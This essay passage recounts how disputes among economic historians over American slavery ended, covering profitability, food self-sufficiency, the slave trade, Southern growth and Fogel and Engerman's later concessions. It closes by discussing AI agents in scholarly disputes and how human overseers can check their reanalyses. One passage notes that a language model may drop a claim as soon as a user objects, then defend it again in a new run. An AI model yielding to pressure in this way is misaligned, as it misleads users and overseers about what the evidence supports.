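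Hiding the result from the overseer works badly if the claim is already in the news or the overseer can guess the result. In that case, an assistant can prepare two versions of the report, identical except that one reverses the finding, and give each to a different reviewer. If only one reviewer objects, for example, that the farms came from too few counties, the overseer should ask both whether the objection would apply to either result. Reviewers often think of objections only after seeing a result they dislike, but some of those objections are correct. An overseer who finds a good objection late should still use it, and should also apply it to the studies that support the consensus.

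## How the disputes ended

Specialists may remain divided over a reversal claim even after careful checking. Economic historians have argued about American slavery since the 1950s, and their disputes stopped for different reasons. Some stopped when a researcher collected new data or exposed an error, and others when the people who had made a claim withdrew it or the field moved on to a better question. In some cases, the participants got tired of arguing. An overseer who hears that a question is settled should find out why the dispute stopped, because scholars who give up from fatigue can leave a wrong answer in place.

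### Whether slavery was profitable

Conrad and Meyer, two economists at Harvard, achieved the most successful reversal in this field. Phillips had inferred from rising slave prices that planters were losing money. Conrad and Meyer replied in 1958 that nobody could tell this from prices without also knowing what an enslaved person earned for the owner.

They analysed the purchase of a person as an investment. They estimated what the planter paid for the person, the land and the equipment, how much cotton a hand produced and what it sold for, the yearly cost of upkeep and supervision, and how long the person would live. In an invented example, a planter pays 1,000 dollars for a man who will bring in 70 dollars a year after all costs, for 30 years. That looks like 7 per cent, but the planter's 1,000 dollars are gone when the man dies. The true return is the interest rate, r, at which the 30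 payments are worth 1,000 dollars today:

1,000 = 70 × (1 − (1 + r)^−30) ÷ r

This gives about 5.7 per cent. If the price rises to 1,400 dollars and yearly earnings rise to 98, the return is the same, so a rising price is compatible with steady profits.

For enslaved women, Conrad and Meyer counted the value of children as well as cotton, since an owner could sell a woman's children or keep them as part of his wealth. Sutch says Phillips had left the children out because he insisted that planters did not breed slaves for sale. Because yields and prices varied across the South, Conrad and Meyer worked through 12 cases and reported a range of results.

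| Investment | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Men, typical land | 4.5 to 6.5% |
| Men, somewhat better land | up to 8% |
| Men, best Mississippi river land | over 10% |
| Women | 7 to 8% |
| Other American investments | 6 to 8% or less |

Returns on enslaved men working typical land barely matched those on other investments. The conclusion that slavery was as profitable as other investments therefore depended partly on good land and on the children enslaved women bore.

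In 1964 the economist Edward Saraydar recalculated the return on male field hands and got between zero and 1.5 per cent, which would have vindicated Phillips. Sutch, Conrad, and Fogel and Engerman all published reasons for rejecting this figure, though Saraydar defended it in a reply. Other researchers tried new data and different versions of the calculation, and mostly found that Conrad and Meyer had underestimated the return on men. Sutch now puts the average for the whole South at 6 to 8 per cent. He took part in the dispute himself, but several independent recalculations support him.

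Phillips had died in 1934 and could not respond. His account collapsed with little protest, partly because historians such as Gray and Stampp had already weakened it. It also helped that Conrad and Meyer presented their work in 1957, the year federal troops enforced school integration in Little Rock, and that many of the young economists who followed them supported the civil rights movement. A politically welcome reversal needs as much checking as an unwelcome one, and this one was checked. Hansen (2016) recalls that by the late 1980s a standard undergraduate history textbook described a thriving slave economy with no hint that this was controversial.

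None of these calculations could show whether slavery would have died out without a war, the question that had made profitability matter. If a slump had halved the man's earnings to 35 dollars, buyers would have offered about 500 dollars for him, and the return would still have been 5.7 per cent. Slavery would have become unprofitable only if enslaved people produced less than their upkeep cost. The economists involved knew this from the start but still spent years refining the number.

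### Whether plantations fed themselves

A weak point in Conrad and Meyer's calculation was that they had no evidence that their cost and yield figures applied to the same kind of plantation. They assumed that a planter spent 7 to 10 dollars a year per hand on bought food and clothing, and that each hand produced 3.5 to 4 bales of cotton. A planter who bought all his provisions might have spent 25 to 40 dollars per hand, but his workers could then have grown more cotton.

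In 1961 the economist Douglass North argued that the South specialised in cotton and bought much of its food from the West. In 1964 Albert Fishlow used receipts from the port of New Orleans to argue that these imports were tiny. Fogel replied that much western food could have travelled through New York and Baltimore and then down the coast. He had no direct evidence of this, so he estimated how much pork and beef people in the seaboard states ate and compared it with what those states produced. The dispute stalled over how much southern hogs weighed at slaughter.

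Settling whether large plantations fed themselves required data from individual farms, which the Parker-Gallman sample provided in 1970. Better hog weights would not have been enough, because even if the South as a whole imported nothing, large plantations might have bought their corn from small farmers nearby. Gallman compared the grain each farm grew with what its people and animals needed. Large farms grew much more grain per person than small ones, and farms with at least 50 acres of improved land had a surplus. He deliberately set the rations high, which made a surplus harder to find. Even so, after feeding their own people, the farms of the cotton South would have had enough left to feed all the enslaved people and a sixth of the free people in the rest of the South.

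It had taken nine years to reach this result, which a later explanation made less surprising. Cotton needed many workers at planting and picking but few in between, and an owner had to feed his workers all year, so he had them grow corn in the slack months. North's idea partly survived. Kentucky, Tennessee, Virginia and North Carolina sold large amounts of grain, and if they count as outside "the South", trade between regions matters again.

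### How many people the traders sold

Enormous numbers of enslaved people were forced to move to the new cotton states, some with their owners and others through traders. Conrad and Meyer noticed that a larger share of enslaved people in the buying states were of prime working age. That would not have happened if owners had refused to sell, but it doesn't show how often they sold.

Researchers argued about the traders' share through the 1970s and 1980s with little progress. Tadman and Pritchett made progress by studying the ages and sexes of the people who moved. A planter who moved his whole plantation took infants and grandparents, while traders mostly bought teenagers and young adults. In a simplified, invented example, suppose that people aged 15 to 24 made up 20 per cent of those who moved with owners and 60 per cent of those whom traders bought. If they made up 44 per cent of everyone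 who moved, the traders' share was (44 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 60 per cent. If 68 per cent of the traders' purchases were instead in that age group, the traders' share falls to 50 per cent.

Tadman estimated in 1989 that 60 to 70 per cent of the enslaved people who were moved had been sold through traders, and Pritchett put the share at about 50 per cent in 2001. Sutch says they seem to have settled the issue, though their estimates give a range rather than a single figure. He used Tadman's share to calculate that an enslaved teenager in Maryland in the 1850s had a 12 to 16 per cent chance of being sold to a trader. With Pritchett's share, the chance would be about 10 or 11 per cent. By either estimate, sale through a trader was a common way of being moved.

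### Whether the South was growing

Before the Civil War, both slaveholders and abolitionists thought the South was falling behind, and they blamed slavery. Engerman challenged this in 1967, calculating that between 1840 and 1860 income per person, counting enslaved people, grew by 1.45 per cent a year in the South and 1.30 per cent in the North. His finding became the last of the ten corrections in *Time on the Cross*.

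Yet the three parts of the South grew by only 1.21, 1.28 and 0.82 per cent. The South as a whole could grow faster than any of its parts because planters and traders were moving people to richer soil. Suppose that income per person is 60 dollars in an old region with 80 per cent of the population, and 90 dollars in a new region with the other 20 per cent. The average is 66 dollars. Over twenty years, income per person rises by 20 per cent in both regions, to 72 and 108 dollars, while the new region's share of the population doubles to 40 per cent. The average is now 86.40 dollars, a rise of 31 per cent, although people who stayed in either region gained only 20 per cent.

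In the North, migration had the opposite effect on the average, because people moved from the richer industrial East to western farms. The southern figure was therefore arithmetically correct but a poor guide to whether southern places were developing. The cotton crop of 1859 also inflated it.

Researchers then asked why the South built so few factories. Fred Bateman and Thomas Weiss found that southern manufacturing returned two to three times as much as southern farming, but that only 6 per cent of planters invested in it. They blamed the planters' poor judgment. Roger Ransom and Sutch argued instead that planters had less reason to put money into mills because they already had security for old age and bad years in the people they owned, whose number kept growing. Emancipation destroyed this wealth, and afterwards the share of national output that went into physical capital rose from under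 15 per cent to well over 20. Much else changed after the war, so the rise supports their argument but doesn't prove it. But the argument explains how slavery could make individual planters rich and hold their region back. Engerman himself seems to have moved in this direction, writing with Kenneth Sokoloff in 2002 that the South had lagged behind the North in developing institutions that let ordinary people take part in commerce.

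### What Fogel and Engerman gave up

*Time on the Cross* made too many claims for any one finding to end the argument. Critics found some of its errors quickly because Fogel and Engerman answered their questions and gave them raw data. Sutch praises them for this, although he considers the book a failure of interpretation. Critics of *Arming America*, by contrast, had to reconstruct the counts themselves.

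Readers could have refuted the claim about Nashville's brothels even without the data, by checking the David Kaser article that Fogel and Engerman had cited. Kaser clearly stated that the census did not record slaves' occupations.

The claim that enslaved people worked better than free ones took much longer to settle. By 1980 Fogel and Engerman had stopped arguing that their efficiency index proved it, but they did not clearly say so. In 1992 they published a reply to Haskell that, in Sutch's view, merely contradicted him. In 2003, 29 years after the original book came out, Fogel finally conceded in a retrospective book that the calculations had not shown superior workers or superior managers. Because the retreat was quiet, the original claim is still in circulation, and many cheap copies of the 1974 book are still for sale.

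Fogel and Engerman changed their minds most clearly about pregnant women. Their 1974 book said that slave health care was at its best for pregnant women, and quoted a planter's instruction to treat them tenderly. Haskell predicted that the project's many research assistants would spend their careers defending the book. Instead, as Weiss recounts, Richard Steckel, Robert Margo and others from the project studied heights and nutrition, and their results strongly contradicted it. In a 1989 afterword, Fogel and Engerman accepted that children had been the main victims of malnutrition and that the overwork of pregnant women explained much of it. Fogel wrote the same year that masters had overworked pregnant women so badly that infant deaths reached "extraordinary levels". The concession is especially credible because the evidence came from people who had good reason to want the old claim to be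 true.

Fogel made that statement in *Without Consent or Contract*, which he wrote alone. It was calmer than *Time on the Cross*, had notes, and discussed the morality of slavery at length. He also acknowledged that enslaved people had worked under constant threat of physical punishment. He kept the efficiency index but now attributed large plantations' higher scores to gang labour and unusually able owners. Gavin Wright objected that the census contains no more information about owners' ability than about gangs.

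Three companion volumes followed in 1992. Judging by citations, their new material on slavery before the war drew no rebuttals. Fogel had announced he was finished with the subject, and most of his critics had moved on too. Sutch suspects that the critics were exhausted and that younger scholars had learned to stay away. The near absence of objections to those volumes is weak evidence that they are right.

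### What economic historians believed in 1995

*Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?* (Whaples, 1995) reported a survey of the field two decades after *Time on the Cross*. Whaples sent forty propositions to 178 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association, about half of them economists and half historians, and 48 per cent replied. Four propositions came from the list of corrections in *Time on the Cross*. The first two in the table describe the old view, so respondents who disagreed with them sided with Fogel and Engerman.

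| Proposition | Group | Agree | Agree with provisos | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planters kept slavery going irrationally | Economists | 2% | 4% | 93% |
| | Historians | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| Slavery was economically dying by the Civil War | Economists | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| | Historians | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| Slave farming was efficient compared with free farming | Economists | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| | Historians | 30% | 35% | 35% |
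| Slaves' material conditions compared favourably with those of free industrial workers | Economists | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| | Historians | 22% | 19% | 58% |

Whaples thought the first two propositions had probably been widely accepted before 1974. The result on efficiency is surprising because most respondents accepted the proposition, at least with provisos, while Sutch says the argument left the book's interpretations "in tatters" and never produced agreement on technical efficiency. Sutch helped lead the attack on the book, so the survey is a useful check on his account.

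The two are more compatible than they first appear, though. Whaples's full wording attributed the efficiency of slave farms to large scale, effective management and "intensive utilization of labor and capital". Someone who thought planters got more work out of people by whipping them could agree with that. Whaples did not ask whether enslaved people were more diligent, whether whipping was rare or whether planters protected families, the claims that had fared worst. According to Weiss, the leading textbook of the time similarly described the efficiency measure as robust but called the sources of the difference a mystery.

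The sample was also small. Whaples counted a consensus for a proposition if no more than a third of respondents disagreed. By that rule the economists had reached a consensus on efficiency and the historians had just missed one. About 37 historians answered the question and 13 disagreed, so one changed answer would have produced a consensus among them too. These historians had chosen to join an association dominated by economists. Whaples acknowledged that economic historians outside it might think differently, and historians who had given up on cliometrics were presumably among the least likely to belong.

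Fogel's earlier reversal claim was more widely accepted. In the 1960s he argued that the American economy would have grown substantially in the nineteenth century even without railways. In the survey, 89 per cent of economists and 66 per cent of historians rejected the older view that it would have grown very little without them.

### Why many historians stopped reading

Part of the reason is that history departments gave up economic history as economists took it over. Oakes, a historian who started graduate school the year *Time on the Cross* came out, says in *A Few Random Thoughts on Capitalism and Slavery* that sometime in the 1980s history departments stopped expecting graduate students to know economic history. He doesn't accept that the mathematics kept people away, since the best economic historians also write readable books. He suspects a difference in manners. In his account, economists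 argue fiercely without taking it personally, while many social and cultural historians treat sharp criticism as a sign of bad politics.

Eric Hilt wrote in The Economic Historian that it is hard to work out how the dispute ended because the literature is a tangle of challenges, replies and counter-replies.

Others objected on moral grounds. Schmidt (2019), in *Two Volumes*, recalls learning as a graduate student that treating people as data points repeats what slaveholders did when they listed human beings as property. Schmidt works with computers and historical data but prefers to chart ships, books and land rather than individuals, and for years thought of *Time on the Cross* as a "still-radioactive site". A method can lose its audience even when its results hold up. Schmidt quotes the economist Trevon Logan, who thinks that most of the field now probably accepts Fogel and Engerman's original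 productivity calculation, but that the audience for economic history shrank dramatically in the meantime.

This led historians to make avoidable mistakes. Oakes describes a prominent historian puzzling over how an agricultural region could have starving slaves and need grain from the Midwest to feed them. Gallman had shown in 1970 that the cotton South grew more than enough. Planters may still have fed people badly, but not because the South was short of corn.

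Economists also lost something, because for decades few of the historians who read archives closely were talking to them. Hilt points out that owners' power mattered even when they did not use it, and not only through the threat of whipping. A young enslaved woman might have married a man she did not want because a husband offered some protection from her owner. A count of assaults would not include her, but Hilt thinks those historians are well placed to find such cases.

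### Whether AI would end a dispute sooner

AI should shorten disputes held up by a lack of data. With scanned census pages, agents might now transcribe and link a sample of 5,000 farms in days. But the census returns already existed when Fishlow and Fogel were arguing about hogs, and the argument progressed only when researchers looked at individual farms instead of trade between regions. If two agents disagree, an overseer can ask each which unread source would change its conclusion, and pay for those sources before paying for another reanalysis.

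Simple errors should also come to light sooner. An agent that opened Kaser's article could have caught the Nashville mistake before publication.

Concessions are harder to speed up. Fogel's concession was informative because he had defended the work for decades and had a reputation to lose. A language model may drop a claim as soon as a user objects, and a new run of the same model may defend it again, so neither response is much evidence about whether the claim is right. A named person should be responsible for answering criticism of an AI reanalysis and for withdrawing it if it fails.

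It is unclear whether AI will help people find better questions. An agent asked to measure the efficiency of slave farms will probably do so rather than suggest a better question. Economists produced eight statistical studies of that efficiency after the first round of criticism and came no closer to agreeing. Agents could produce hundreds more without settling the disagreement.

Disputes may no longer end through exhaustion. People retire or get bored, but an AI agent can write another reply whenever somebody pays for one. Suppose that each paper in a dispute prompts 0.8 further papers on average. The expected total, counting the original, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5. If AI raises the average to 0.95, the expected total is 20. An overseer who needs a week to assess each paper would spend five weeks on the first dispute and 20 on the second, on average. If each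 paper prompts one or more further papers on average, the expected total has no limit. AI could also lower the average if authors used it to find and answer the obvious objections before publishing. At 0.5, the expected total is 2.

Easily produced counterclaims can do harm even when specialists ignore them. *Production by Enslaved Workers and the US GNP* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2024) warns that misleading factoids can have "great staying power" on a subject as widely discussed as slavery. Someone who dislikes a sound finding can make it look disputed without refuting it. Twenty plausible replies may be enough, because a reader without time to assess them will reasonably conclude that the experts disagree.

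An editor can limit replies to those that identify a specific mistake or cite a new source, and can keep a public list of unanswered objections. An AI agent could draft and update the list. Hilt tried to make the complicated exchange of replies over *Time on the Cross* accessible to people outside economics in an essay published about 45 years after the book.
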